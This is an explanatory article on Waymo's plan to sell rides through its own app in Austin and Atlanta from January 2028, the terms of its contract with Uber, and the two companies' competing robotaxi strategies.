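# Waymo's plan to sell rides through its own app in Austin and Atlanta from 2028, and what it means for Uber's robotaxi strategy

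## What Waymo and Uber agreed, and what changes in 2028

Waymo is an American company that runs robotaxis, or driverless taxis. It began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. In most of the cities it serves, people book its cars through the Waymo app. The exceptions are Austin and Atlanta, where people can book them only through Uber, a ride-hailing company whose app otherwise sends cars with human drivers. Waymo has told Uber that from January 2028 it will also take bookings in those two cities through its own app.

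Waymo wants a direct channel, with riders booking through its own app, while Uber wants to be an aggregator, an app that gathers riders and sends them vehicles supplied by many drivers or companies. Until now, Waymo's service in Austin and Atlanta has followed Uber's model, with Waymo supplying the vehicles.

At the beginning of November 2026 Waymo had roughly 4,000 vehicles and was giving more than 500,000 trips a week in 14 cities, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026). Waymo had reached the fourteenth city in September, when, as Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported, it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. The count matches Waymo's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which lists twelve cities where anyone can ride through the Waymo app, plus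 Austin and Atlanta through Uber. (Las Vegas, where Waymo was still letting riders in gradually, would make fifteen.)

Waymo does not publish its fleet size by city. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, cites figures Bloomberg gathered in September that put the total fleet at at least 3,800 cars, with more than 300 in Austin and more than 200 in Atlanta. The Austin and Atlanta figures came from Uber. On those figures, the two cities together have about one in eight of Waymo's cars. The San Francisco area alone has more than 1,200.

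The trip figure is a minimum, and it is months old. Waymo first announced 500,000 paid rides a week in late March 2026 and was still saying "over half a million" on 17 November, as the forecasting company FutureSearch noted, although it had opened several cities in between. Herger, scaling up from the 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco area, guessed that the whole fleet provides 4 million a month, or more than 900,000 a week. That assumes cars elsewhere are as busy as those in San Francisco, which nobody has shown. By the official figures, the average Waymo makes about 18 paid trips a day. This is a rough measure of utilisation, which in the industry can mean either the number of paid trips a vehicle makes in a day or the share of its available time it spends on them.

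### Who does what on a ride

Riders in Austin and Atlanta cannot specifically order a Waymo. They request an ordinary ride in the Uber app, such as UberX (the standard class) or Uber Comfort, and Uber matches them with either a Waymo or a human-driven car. A service that uses both kinds of car to fill the same ride requests is a mixed network (Uber's term is "hybrid"). If the match is a Waymo, the app tells the rider, who can accept it or switch to a human-driven car before the car sets off.

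Several conditions limit a rider's chance of being matched with a Waymo. Waymo says on its page about the Uber service that the trip must be inside the service area and that requests close to a free Waymo get priority. Uber excludes larger and shared ride types, trips to and from either city's airport, and teenagers' accounts, according to *Your autonomous ride is arriving now*. Riders who want a robotaxi can improve their odds with a setting in the Uber app, but Liedtke (2025) noted in *Uber and Waymo launch driverless ride service in Austin*, on the day the service opened, that the setting does not guarantee one.

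The rider pays the normal Uber rate for the class requested, shown in advance in the Uber app, and owes no tip. When the car arrives, it displays the rider's initials on its roof, and the rider unlocks it and starts the trip from the Uber app. Waymo's system, which the company calls the Waymo Driver, then drives the car. It consists of cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), an onboard computer, and software that locates the car, predicts what everything around it will do and plans its movements.

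Waymo (2024) described the rest of the division of work when it announced the Austin and Atlanta service. Uber manages and dispatches the fleet and provides cleaning, repair and general depot operations, which must include charging because the fleet is all-electric. Waymo supplies the cars, tests and operates the driving system, and handles roadside assistance and some rider support. Its staff can speak to passengers inside the car, but a rider who leaves a bag behind contacts Uber. Uber shares the depot work with a partner company, Avomo, which helps it oversee the fleet, according to *Waymo weighs ending Uber robotaxi partnership* (Vimal, 2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting.

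The companies' complaints about each other mostly follow this division. Waymo has objected to how clean the cars are and how they are routed, while Uber has objected to Waymo's cars becoming unavailable in bad weather. When dozens of Waymos blocked a cul-de-sac in Atlanta in May 2026, the Financial Times' sources blamed Uber for routing them there. If they are right, Uber's job includes deciding where the cars go between passengers, even though Waymo's software drives them.

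Uber's role is asset-light, meaning it runs the service without owning the vehicles. When the two companies announced the service and its opening, they gave no figure for the platform share, the part of each fare that the booking app keeps.

### From a lawsuit to a shared service

Before the companies became partners, Waymo sued Uber, alleging that Uber's former chief executive, Travis Kalanick, had conspired with a former Google engineer, Anthony Levandowski, to steal Waymo's self-driving technology. They settled for $245 million mid-trial in 2018, according to CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis coming to Austin and Atlanta next year via Uber app*. In March of that year, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and Uber later sold its self-driving division. After that, Uber could offer robotaxis on its app only if another company supplied them.

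In May 2023, Waymo and Uber signed a multi-year agreement for Phoenix, where Waymo already ran a large service of its own. Waymo committed a set number of vehicles and kept taking bookings on its own app throughout the city. Uber's customers could get their first Waymo rides that October. In its announcement that month, Waymo (2023) named Austin as the next city to open on its own app, so selling rides there only through Uber was a change of plan.

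On 13 September 2024, Waymo announced that its service would come to Austin and Atlanta "only on the Uber app", with a fleet that would grow to hundreds of cars. Fortune (2024) called Uber the "sole app" for Waymo rides in both cities. Waymo was then giving about 100,000 trips a week in three cities, a fifth of the number it later reached, and Uber could offer an established customer base. For a few months, a limited group of early riders in Austin used the Waymo app, on the understanding that Waymo would move the whole service to Uber the following year.

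Uber opened the Austin service to the public on 4 March 2025, over 37 square miles (Uber, 2025). Atlanta followed on 24 June with 65 square miles, and Austin had 100 Waymos by then, according to Maredia, Uber's head of autonomous mobility, in *Atlanta* (2025). By September 2026, the service covered about 150 square miles in Austin and more than 100 in Atlanta, according to figures Herger relayed.

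After Atlanta, Waymo announced no more cities where its cars would appear on Uber, and by the following summer it had opened six more cities on its own app. The Next Web's *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after nearly three years* (2026) reported that the companies' small Phoenix arrangement lapsed in May 2026. That left Austin and Atlanta as the only cities where the two worked together.

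### The notice in July and the interview in November

On Friday 24 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Waymo was exploring ways out of its agreements with Uber. Uber confirmed the same day that Waymo had notified it of a plan to start selling rides through Waymo's own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028, and Uber's shares fell by more than four per cent.

Nearly everything the public learned that day about the terms came from Uber. Its spokesperson, quoted in Transport Topics' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*, said that Waymo would launch "alongside their existing deployment with Uber", and that the Waymo cars now on Uber would stay there until at least May 2028, when the current contract ends. Uber also told the Financial Times that the contract lets Waymo enter the two cities on its own from January 2028. Waymo's statement to the newspaper was much vaguer.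 The part Vimal quoted was about giving riders "a choice in how they experience this technology" and didn't mention either city.

Waymo explained the decision more fully over three months later, in an interview that Bloomberg published on 4 November. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, told Bloomberg's programme The Circuit that the early experience of riders on partners' apps was "a little bit of a crapshoot" and that Waymo wanted its own relationship with riders. She also described working with Uber as "a really important part of our journey". The deal remained in place, and two days later EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028* (2026) still described Uber as the only app on which people in those cities could book a Waymo.

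The headlines suggested that the partnership was ending. Slashdot's said Waymo was cutting ties. The same week, Ubergizmo published *Waymo To End Uber Partnership And Launch Standalone App In 2028* (2026), although the article reported that Uber intended to keep Waymo's cars on its platform. The Next Web's earlier headline, *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (2026), published in July, was more accurate, but the article called the change a "split".

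According to the Financial Times, people inside Waymo had discussed leaving the Uber agreements altogether, and the company has not ruled that out. The notice, however, only covered adding a second way to book. The same report compared this first step to Waymo's arrangement in Nashville, where riders can book through Waymo's own app or through Uber's rival Lyft. As of November 2026, neither company had announced a complete break.

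Waymo's app already exists, although the term "standalone app" suggests a new product. People use it to book rides in Waymo's twelve other cities, but a San Francisco user visiting Austin today has to book through Uber. From January 2028, the app will also work in Austin and Atlanta.

### Two dates in 2028

Press reports have often confused January 2028 with May 2028. Huang (2026), in *Waymo weighs ending Uber robotaxi role as app control battle intensifies*, wrote that Uber's exclusive role ends in May, when the contract expires. Webull's *Waymo Eyes Uber Exit as Robotaxi Rivalry Heats Up* gave January as the contract's expiry date. According to Uber, exclusivity ends in January, when Waymo may begin selling rides directly, but the contract continues and keeps the present fleet on Uber until May at the earliest.

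Riders will see no change before January 2028, and will then have a choice of the Uber and Waymo apps for some months. Neither company has said which cars will serve Waymo's app. Uber's commitment concerns the "current fleet", so Waymo might add vehicles for its own bookings, or the companies might agree to let the same vehicles serve both apps.

What happens after May 2028 is also unsettled. In November Uber said it would keep listing Waymo's cars as long as the two companies have an agreement. That is friendlier than the headlines, but it commits Uber to very little, since the only known agreement could end in May. Waymo's cars will be on Uber that summer only if both companies agree to a renewal.

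The January date also matters to Uber because it seems to be when Uber can start offering other companies' robotaxis in Austin and Atlanta. Uber's spokesperson said in July that Waymo's launch "would end Waymo's exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta" and would "allow us to launch with other AV providers in those cities". (AV stands for autonomous vehicle, one that drives itself; here it nearly always means a robotaxi.) Uber would hardly need to be allowed to do this if it were already free to. So the restriction seems to have run both ways, with Waymo selling rides in the two cities only through Uber, and Uber offering no robotaxis there except Waymo's. The 2024 announcement mentioned only Uber's right to be the only app with Waymo's cars, and most reports focused on Uber losing that right.

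That reading relies on Uber's account, because the contract is not public. Uber's shares were falling that day, and it had an obvious interest in presenting the news as giving it more freedom. But its claim about the contract is specific, and Waymo could contradict it. The claim also makes commercial sense, because a supplier that gives up its own app in a city would probably ask for something in return. Uber's wording ties its release to Waymo's launch, so if Waymo started later than January 2028, Uber might also have to wait to bring another company's robotaxis into Austin or Atlanta.

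## Waymo's case for its own app

### The remark in context

In a November interview with Emily Chang, Tekedra Mawakana said, "In the early days, we would partner because we didn't have the scale." She called partnering "a little bit of a crapshoot" and described the uncertainty from a rider's point of view: "Will I get a Waymo? Will I not get a Waymo?" Most reports of the interview led with the word "crapshoot", and several applied it to something other than partnering. The Bloomberg extract on Slashdot, quoted here, has the fuller version.

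She complained only that someone who opened a partner's app could not know whether a driverless car would come. Her complaint was about the past, and it did not cover Uber's prices, waiting times or drivers. She then called working with Uber an important part of Waymo's journey.

The retellings differ from this. Slashdot's own summary, printed just above the extract, says Mawakana called the *current* Uber experience a crapshoot. TechCrunch, as quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), wrote that the experience "has been" one. Ubergizmo reported that the overall user experience had become inconsistent and quoted her word as "lottery".

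Uber still matches riders in Austin and Atlanta in much the same way, so the present tense describes the service fairly. But it makes an explanation of why Waymo once needed partners read like a judgment of how Uber is doing now. The phrase "early days" also fits the history a little awkwardly, because in Phoenix, where the partnership began, riders who disliked leaving the match to chance could open Waymo's app instead. The later deal in Austin and Atlanta removed that option.

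Mawakana said Waymo wants a direct channel because riders want one consistent app across cities and the company wants its own relationship with them. She also implied a third reason, that Waymo no longer lacks scale. Waymo has published a lot of evidence about its scale but very little about the first two reasons.

### Whether Waymo still lacks scale

"Scale" here seems to mean customers rather than cars. When the partnership began, Waymo (2023) wrote of the "massive scale" of Uber's ride and delivery networks. EconoTimes understood Mawakana in the same way, reporting that Waymo had turned to Uber for its broad base of riders. Liedtke noted that when the Austin service opened in 2025, people were already using Waymo's own app in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

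Waymo's customer base has grown quickly since then. By February 2026 it was giving about 400,000 trips a week, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026), four times as many as when it announced the Austin and Atlanta deal. Waymo also raised $16 billion that month at a valuation of $126 billion, so it can afford advertising and depots in two more cities. In October it added nearly 250 square miles of service in a week across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026).

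The cities that Waymo has opened since Atlanta are probably better evidence than these totals, because it opened all of them without Uber's customers. San Francisco shows how far Waymo's own app can get against Uber. When Waymo launched there in August 2023, Uber had 66% of the market and Lyft 34%, according to figures relayed by the blogger Donnelly. Uber's share later fell to 55% and Lyft's to 22%, level with Waymo's. The figures cover only rides that start and end inside Waymo's area, which excludes airport trips and somewhat overstates Waymo's share. Donnelly took the figures to mean that riders have little loyalty to any ride-hailing app as long as waiting times are reasonable. That helps a newcomer win customers, but it also means that Waymo could lose them if its cars took too long to arrive.

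Waymo's prospects in Austin depend on more than its national growth, because riders there care only about the cars nearby. Waymo had 300 cars in the city in April 2026, according to Axios' *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like* (2026). Its service area was 130 square miles, up from about 40 a year earlier, and its cars had driven 10.7 million miles there with nobody at the wheel. By September the service area had grown further, but the published fleet figure had hardly changed. The San Francisco area had about four times as many cars.

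San Francisco is an unusually large market for Waymo, though, so its other cities are a fairer comparison. Of the 3,800 or so cars in the September count, about 1,700 were in the San Francisco area, Austin and Atlanta together. That leaves roughly 2,100 for the other eleven cities, or fewer than 200 each on average. Los Angeles and Phoenix, two of the oldest markets, presumably have more than that, and the newest cities fewer. So Austin and Atlanta each seem to have more Waymos already than a typical city where Waymo runs its own app. Waymo evidently thinks a fleet of that size is enough to open with, though that doesn't prove the service in those other cities is good.

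Two facts count against the claim that scale is no longer a problem. In February Mawakana described a path to a million trips a week during 2026, but in early November Waymo's official minimum was still half that. If Herger's higher estimate is right, Waymo is much closer to the target than it has disclosed. Two weeks after the interview, Waymo stopped using freeways across the United States following a ban in California, according to Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026). Waymo called the restriction temporary. While it lasts, someone using Waymo's app for a trip across town has to accept a slower route or use another service, such as Uber, which can send a human driver.

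### One app in every city

Bloomberg reported that Mawakana cited growing demand for a consistent service from a single app, especially among people from San Francisco and other places where Waymo's app already works. "We've gotten that feedback from the riders in those markets," she said.

It is not clear which markets she meant. EconoTimes took her to mean Austin and Atlanta, in which case the people asking for a Waymo app now use the service through Uber. In Bloomberg's article, the markets mentioned closest to her remark are San Francisco and the other cities with Waymo's own app. If she meant those, the feedback comes from existing Waymo customers who travel, and is weaker evidence of discontent in Austin and Atlanta. The order of Bloomberg's sentences favours the second reading, but a reporter's paraphrase separates the two quotations, so she may not have made the points in that order.

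Either way, the only evidence of demand is her statement, and she gave no number of requests, survey, or count of Waymo customers who visit the two cities. The complaint is still easy to believe, because visitors from San Francisco see Waymos that they can't hail with the Waymo app. But visitors often want a car most when they land, and Waymo's app won't help with that trip unless its cars serve the two cities' airports by 2028.

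Reece was pleased about the coming change and wrote of Mawakana's complaint, "That's it exactly." But he added that Uber could have fixed the problem with a new user interface. He has a point, because riders who want consistency want two separate things, and a new interface could provide one of them. The first is to be sure of getting a Waymo. A button in Uber's app for ordering only Waymos would solve that, and Uber told Bloomberg that Waymo decided to leave out such an option. The second is to use the same account, with the same saved places and payment card, in every city where Waymo operates, which no change to Uber's app could provide. Even in Waymo's own app, riders are guaranteed only the kind of car and have to wait when every Waymo nearby is taken.

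In July, Waymo's spokesperson emphasized choice instead, saying that a "vibrant and collaborative AV ecosystem" gives riders options, in a statement reprinted in Webull's *Is Waymo's Latest Announcement Bad News for Uber?*. That supports having more apps, whereas Mawakana argued in November for using one. The arguments are compatible if they concern different riders. In early 2028, an Austin resident will be able to choose between two apps, while a Waymo customer who travels will need only one. Still, the shift in reasoning within a few months makes it harder to treat either statement as the full explanation.

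### The relationship with the rider

"It's important for us to have that relationship with the rider," Mawakana told Bloomberg. In Austin and Atlanta, Uber has most of that relationship, and Waymo has little contact with customers outside the ride itself.

Mawakana had said more about why riders matter in a talk at Stanford's business school on 21 May, two months before the notice to Uber became public. The moderator named Uber among Waymo's competitors and asked why Waymo would win. She answered that "riders are going to choose", that they would choose the company they had grown to trust, and that Waymo would have to earn that trust again every day. The Stanford Daily's *Waymo co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana outlines vision for a world of autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives the date of the talk, and McDowell (2026) published the transcript in August.

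She did not mention the Uber contract, so applying her answer to it is an inference, but it fits well. Uber riders in Austin can decline a Waymo, but those who liked their last one have no sure way to request another. If Waymo expects to win because riders prefer it, it needs a way for them to choose it.

According to the talk, Waymo began in San Francisco and Los Angeles with a limited group of early users, picked for their varied backgrounds and transport needs. Some said closer ties with public transport would be useful, and Waymo then gave a credit in Los Angeles to people connecting between a Waymo and public transport. Waymo can make that kind of offer itself where it has its own app, but in Austin it would need Uber to change the price.

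Other parts of the same talk weaken the case for a direct channel. Mawakana said that Waymo is building a driver, not vehicles, and that the same driver will later power delivery vans, long-haul trucks and, under licence to carmakers, privately owned cars. Waymo started with ride-hailing because this was a chance to "educate the public" about the technology. Uber's app has an advantage for that purpose because it offers Waymos to people who only asked for an UberX, including some who would never install a robotaxi company's app. Mawakana described often meeting people who had thought they would never get into a Waymo. Uber can offer such people a ride, whereas Waymo's app mostly reaches those who have already decided to try one. Waymo's plan to license its driver to carmakers also makes it hard for the company to object in principle to reaching customers through another business.

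### Reasons Waymo has not given

Commentators have inferred commercial motives beyond those Mawakana named, and some of these commentators have money at stake. Huang presented the whole dispute as a battle over control of the app.

Waymo's most obvious motive is to keep the whole fare. *Waymo trades fares for demand*, by the research firm Sacra, describes the Uber arrangement as an exchange in which Waymo gives up part of each fare because Uber's existing customers keep Waymo's cars busier than its own app could. If so, the exchange gets worse for Waymo as its app grows, because it pays Uber for customers it could have reached anyway. However, Waymo would gain less from leaving than Uber's share of the fares, because it would take on the costs of advertising, payments and customer service, plus any depot work that Uber stopped doing. It would also lose money on every car that stood idle for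 longer.

Control over prices may matter to Waymo as much as its share of each fare. On its own app, Waymo can charge extra for a driverless car, cut fares when demand is low, and test what people will pay, none of which it can do at Uber's standard rates. The newsletter Asymmetric Investing's *Waymo & Uber Break-Up*, whose writer owns shares in both companies, cites Waymo Premier, an invitation-only membership at $29.99 a month. Members get priority for pickups, up to five free cancellations a month, early access in new cities, and 10% of each fare back as credit, with more at busy times. At the 10% rate, a member has to spend about $300 a month before the credit covers the fee.

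The scheme is aimed at frequent riders, the customers a ride-hailing company most wants to keep. It depends on Waymo deciding who gets the next free car, but Uber dispatches the fleet in Austin and Atlanta, so Waymo can't promise anyone priority there. A membership is also worth more when it works in more cities, which gives Waymo a commercial reason for the consistency that Mawakana presented as a request from riders.

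The same newsletter argues that Waymo can make its own app work because people know its name. When a ride booked through Uber goes well, some of the credit goes to Uber, and the rider will open Uber's app next time. But Waymo can be blamed for problems whoever caused them. People in the blocked cul-de-sac in Atlanta saw Waymo's cars in the way, regardless of who had routed them there, and a dirty car also reflects badly on Waymo. This may be a stronger argument for Waymo to run its own depots than its own app, since an app alone would not change who cleans or routes the cars.

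Asymmetric Investing also expects Uber to make the most money in the end, because people will check two apps for a ride "but not three or four or five". It meant this as a warning to smaller robotaxi companies, but if it is right, Waymo also has a reason to hurry. Most riders in Austin and Atlanta presumably have Uber already, which leaves room for one more app, and that could be Lyft. The longer Waymo waits to offer rides through its own app in those cities, the easier it is for another company to become the second choice.

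Trip data is a more speculative motive, and Mawakana did not raise it. Waymo's cars record the roads they drive on whichever app sends them, so Waymo loses no driving data by working through Uber. But it probably does not see the demand it failed to serve. Uber knows who asked for a ride and got a human driver, who looked at the price and closed the app, and where one person goes over a month of trips. Those records would help Waymo decide how many cars a city needs and where they should wait between rides. The contract might already give Waymo some of this information, which would weaken the motive.

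### Depending on a competitor

Uber is also a rival, and it has been helping Waymo's other rivals. Electrek reported that Uber planned to offer robotaxis from Lucid and Nuro in San Francisco, Waymo's home market, by late 2026. It also reported that Uber had chosen the British company Wayve for London, where Waymo was preparing its own fleet. The Road to Autonomy, an industry newsletter, argued that Uber needs to "fragment the market" quickly, by spreading the supply of robotaxis over many companies, to reduce what it called Uber's Waymo risk. That may be sensible advice for Uber, but it means Waymo's partner has an interest in making Waymo replaceable.

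Each company has also lobbied for rules that would hurt the other. 凤凰网's *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times' reporting, reports that Uber proposed a New Jersey rule requiring human drivers to provide at least 85% of trips on any platform offering robotaxis during a three-year pilot. Uber could easily meet that requirement, but an app offering only robotaxis could not. The summary also reports that Waymo favoured high licence fees for new operators of autonomous vehicles, which would fall on the younger companies that Uber hopes to use in Waymo's place. It adds that Uber wrote to Waymo about its cars illegally passing school buses. Uber had good reason to raise that regardless of the partnership, but the lobbying is hard to explain except as competition.

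Depending on Uber would hurt Waymo more once Uber could offer other robotaxis in Austin and Atlanta. Uber's software would then assign each request to one company's car. Without another way to reach riders there, Waymo would have to accept whatever share of trips and cut of the fare Uber offered. Its own app gives Waymo an alternative. If the app opens in January 2028, Waymo will have four months of its own bookings before the earliest date its contract with Uber can end. It would then know roughly how much it needs Uber, which would help it negotiate a renewal.

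With its own app, Waymo can keep its cars in use if a partnership with Uber ends. When the Phoenix partnership ended in May 2026, Waymo put the cars back into its own fleet, according to a statement in Engadget's *Uber is no longer offering Waymo rides in Phoenix*. They continued to operate through Waymo's app, a public transport scheme and deliveries. If the Austin contract ended today, the cars there would have no app to take bookings. Phoenix was a small case, though. Waymo counted "hundreds of thousands" of trips with Uber there over more than two and a half years, fewer than it now provides in two weeks across all cities.

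Investors seem to have thought Uber was more exposed than Waymo. Uber's shares closed below $66, their lowest in more than a year, on the day the notice became public (The Next Web, 2026). The two cities have only about 500 Waymos between them, which could hardly justify that price alone, so shareholders more likely saw the notice as a sign of what the leading robotaxi company would do elsewhere.

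### The comparison with Google

The travel business is one test of the argument about dependence. Hotels and booking sites came to get many of their customers through Google searches and paid Google for advertisements to stay visible. Google then began showing flight and hotel prices itself. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who ran the booking site Expedia until 2017, has reportedly warned that Uber must not come to depend on AI assistants as travel companies came to depend on Google.

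People might ask an AI assistant for a car without ever opening Uber. The assistant's owner could then charge Uber for the booking, or send the customer to whichever service paid more. Waymo faces the same risk in Austin, where it supplies the cars and Uber controls access to the customers. If Uber accepts this reasoning about assistants, it cannot easily dismiss Waymo's case for having its own app.

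Waymo's position differs from a hotel's, mostly in ways that make it safer. Google could choose among thousands of hotels and change its rankings at will. Uber has a contract with Waymo and, for now, no other robotaxis to offer in the two cities. Uber also looks after the cars, a service search engines don't provide to hotels, so Waymo pays for more than an introduction to customers.

Travel companies built apps and loyalty schemes so that regular customers would come to them directly, but they generally kept advertising on Google to reach everyone else. This precedent supports Waymo's plan to take its own bookings in Austin and Atlanta, but gives the company little reason to remove its cars from Uber when the contract allows.

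## Uber's case for one app with many robotaxi suppliers

Uber's executives expect some robotaxi companies to have their own apps. They argue that these companies will also want Uber's riders, because a robotaxi earns money only while it carries passengers and Uber has more ways to keep it busy. They have made this argument mostly to investors, some of whom began to doubt Uber's future as Waymo launched its own app in more cities, according to Transport Topics.

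### Riders, peaks and places robotaxis can't go

Uber's case starts with the people who already use its app. On Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), its chief financial officer, Balaji Krishnamurthy, said that in the denser parts of the United States, more than half of the people who could use Uber did so in the past year. That spares a new robotaxi company much of the work of finding riders. On a call with investors in February, Khosrowshahi listed "deep demand density" among the strengths that robotaxis would amplify, according to Uber's transcript (2026). Density here means that many people in the same area want rides at about the same time, so a car that has just dropped off one passenger has less distance to drive empty before the next.

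Demand also changes a great deal from hour to hour, a problem Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, raised in March 2025 (Business Today, 2025). A company with enough robotaxis for its busiest hours will leave many of them unused the rest of the time. If it buys fewer, riders can't rely on getting one when demand is high. In February 2026, Uber said that demand on a typical Monday can be less than half that of a Saturday night, and that demand in the quietest part of a day can fall to about 5% of the peak (Donnelly, *Are AVs about to disrupt the disruptor?*).

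Uber's answer is a mixed network, in which robotaxis take the trips that come in at all hours and human drivers join them when demand rises. The Eno Center for Transportation, a policy research organisation, makes the same case in *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* (2026). It borrows the electricity industry's word "baseload" for the steady demand that robotaxis would serve.

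In a passage quoted by Constellation Research, Uber says drivers can meet spikes in demand and "take a break during demand troughs". But most drivers use their own cars and earn little or nothing while they wait for work, so they bear part of the cost that the robotaxi company avoids by owning fewer cars. The rest is a real saving, since many drivers would own a car anyway and can do something else in the quiet hours.

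Human drivers also cover trips that robotaxis can't make. When Waymo's service in Austin covered only 37 square miles, Macdonald pointed out that Uber could send a human driver to anyone travelling outside that area, to the airport or on a highway, according to IBTimes UK's *Uber's Robotaxis Are 99% Busier Than Human Drivers*. The Austin area is now about four times as large, which weakens this part of the argument, but Uber still sends only human drivers to the airport. Human drivers can also cover trips that robotaxis can't make in bad weather.

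Uber added in a May 2026 policy paper that robotaxi companies tend to stay in dense districts because they make the most money there, according to Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* (2026). A mixed network would let people elsewhere get a ride from the same app. Uber has a commercial interest in those places. Khosrowshahi wrote in Uber's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026) that its business in suburbs and sparser areas is growing about 1.5 times as fast as in denser ones, and that fewer than one in ten potential users there used it in the past year. Robotaxis are unlikely to reach many of those areas soon, so Uber has room to grow where Waymo does not compete.

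### An invented city with an evening peak

Suppose a city has 1,000 ride requests an hour for 21 hours of the day and 3,000 an hour for three hours in the evening. Suppose also that any car, with or without a human driver, can complete two trips an hour. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out charging time.

The city needs 500 cars for most of the day and 1,500 in the evening. If robotaxis alone must meet the peak, their owner has to buy 1,500, and 1,000 of them sit idle for 21 hours a day. In a mixed network, 500 robotaxis run all day and night, and 1,000 human drivers join them in the evening.

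| Invented city, per day | Robotaxis alone | Mixed network |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | 1,500 | 500 |
| Robotaxis idle outside the peak | 1,000 | 0 |
| Trips per robotaxi | 20 | 48 |
| Human drivers needed at the peak | 0 | 1,000 |
| Trips by human drivers | 0 | 6,000 |

The 1,000 extra robotaxis make only 6,000 trips a day, or six each. If a robotaxi costs $100 a day to own and maintain (another invented figure), that is about $2 a trip for the 500 cars that work all day and nearly $17 a trip for the extra cars. At an evening fare of $15, an extra car would take in $90 a day and lose money.

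Modest changes to those figures reverse the result. If a robotaxi costs $50 a day, or if the evening fare rises to $20, the extra cars cover their costs even though they are parked most of the day. So Uber is right that a fleet sized for peak demand is wasteful, but whether it is unprofitable depends on how cheap robotaxis become and how much riders will pay at busy times.

Platform Aeronaut's *AV Rideshare Fleet Sizing* modeled this for real cities, and its results are unfavorable to Uber in the long run. It concluded that the most profitable robotaxi fleet in large American metropolitan areas would cover 98% to 99% of demand, leaving very little work for human drivers. In the invented city, serving 98% of trips would take 1,400 cars, nearly as many as the peak requires. The model assumes that robotaxi companies cut fares sharply in quiet hours to fill their cars. It also implies about 319,000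 robotaxis in the 20 largest metropolitan areas, about 80 times Waymo's current fleet. Platform Aeronaut expects the mixed network to matter most while fleets are growing, and they will be growing for years.

By Uber's own figures, a mixed network would also leave most of the invented city's 500 robotaxis parked at night. If the quietest hour has only 5% of peak demand, requests would fall to 150 an hour, and 75 cars could handle them. Staff could use those hours to charge and clean the parked robotaxis, but some idle time would remain whichever app took the bookings. Uber claims that it keeps robotaxis busier than Waymo's own app does, but a hypothetical example can't confirm that it does so in practice.

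### What many suppliers would give Uber

The argument about peaks holds even with only one robotaxi company. Uber could run a mixed network with Waymo as its only robotaxi supplier, as it does in Austin and Atlanta. But Khosrowshahi said on the Decoder podcast in May that he wants "every safe robot driver on the platform", according to a column in Jewish World Review.

Some of the reasons for using several suppliers are practical. Different companies' cars may have permission to use different roads or airports, and if a recall or a regulator stops one fleet, the others can keep running. In November, Waymo stopped all of its cars in the United States from using freeways at once. An aggregator could have kept offering driverless trips across town if it had a second supplier whose cars could still use freeways.

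Bargaining power probably matters more. Suppose five companies each supply a fifth of the robotaxis on Uber in a city. If one of them demands a larger share of each fare, Uber can refuse, lose that company's cars and still have four-fifths of its robotaxis. If a single company supplies them all, it can press Uber to take a smaller share, and Uber's only alternative is to send human drivers. That is still a good alternative today, when robotaxis make up less than 0.5% of Uber's trips, but it would be a poor one if robotaxis became much cheaper than human drivers or if riders insisted on them.

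Khosrowshahi said on the August call that robotaxis would spread slowly, giving Uber time to develop its other partnerships and create "a competitive playing field with attractive commercials", meaning attractive financial terms in its deals. Suppliers that compete for Uber's riders have to offer Uber better terms, and Uber might pass some of the benefit on to riders as lower fares. For Waymo, which leads the American market, that competition is mostly a disadvantage.

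The plan depends on several companies developing robotaxis good enough for people to treat them as interchangeable. In the August remarks, Khosrowshahi compared robotaxis with AI models to argue that this will happen. A few years ago, he wrote, many observers expected one general-purpose model to win, but several leading models emerged, along with a growing number that anyone can download. He expects different robotaxi companies to do best in different places and with different vehicles.

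The comparison with AI models helps Uber's case less than it seems to. Several companies make leading AI models, but they also sell them through their own popular apps, which is what Waymo wants to do with rides. Khosrowshahi acknowledged that AI companies sell both directly and through other businesses, and noted that robotaxis, unlike AI models, need approval and physical operations in each market. Those requirements make an experienced local operator useful to newcomers, but they also slow newcomers down, which gives Waymo longer to build up customers before it has serious competition.

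### Uber's response to Waymo's notice

When Waymo's notice became public in July, Uber's spokesperson said the end of exclusivity would let Uber launch with other robotaxi companies in Austin and Atlanta. Khosrowshahi was more conciliatory when an analyst asked him about the two cities on 5 August. He called Waymo "a very, very important partner", praised its product, and said he believed Uber would continue to operate in both cities next year. He also said Uber wanted to make sure it was "not dependent on one partner".

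He did not promise to bring another company's cars to either city. On the same call, he listed places where Uber planned to launch robotaxis with other companies, including the San Francisco Bay Area, Las Vegas, London and Los Angeles, but not Austin or Atlanta. This is not surprising, because Uber could not expect to be free to launch with other companies there for another 17 months. Uber has yet to use its right to replace Waymo in those cities, but some of its partners are making progress elsewhere. Gil (2026) reported in *Uber’s Robotaxis Are Going Fully Driverless in the Bay Area* that in November, Uber, Nuro and Lucid began testing robotaxis without safety drivers on public roads in the Bay Area.

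### Why a successful supplier would stay

A robotaxi company with a better service and plenty of its own riders has little reason to share its fares with Uber. The companies that most need Uber's customers are those with the fewest of their own. If their cars are also worse than Waymo's, Uber will struggle to compete with Waymo's app, even with many suppliers.

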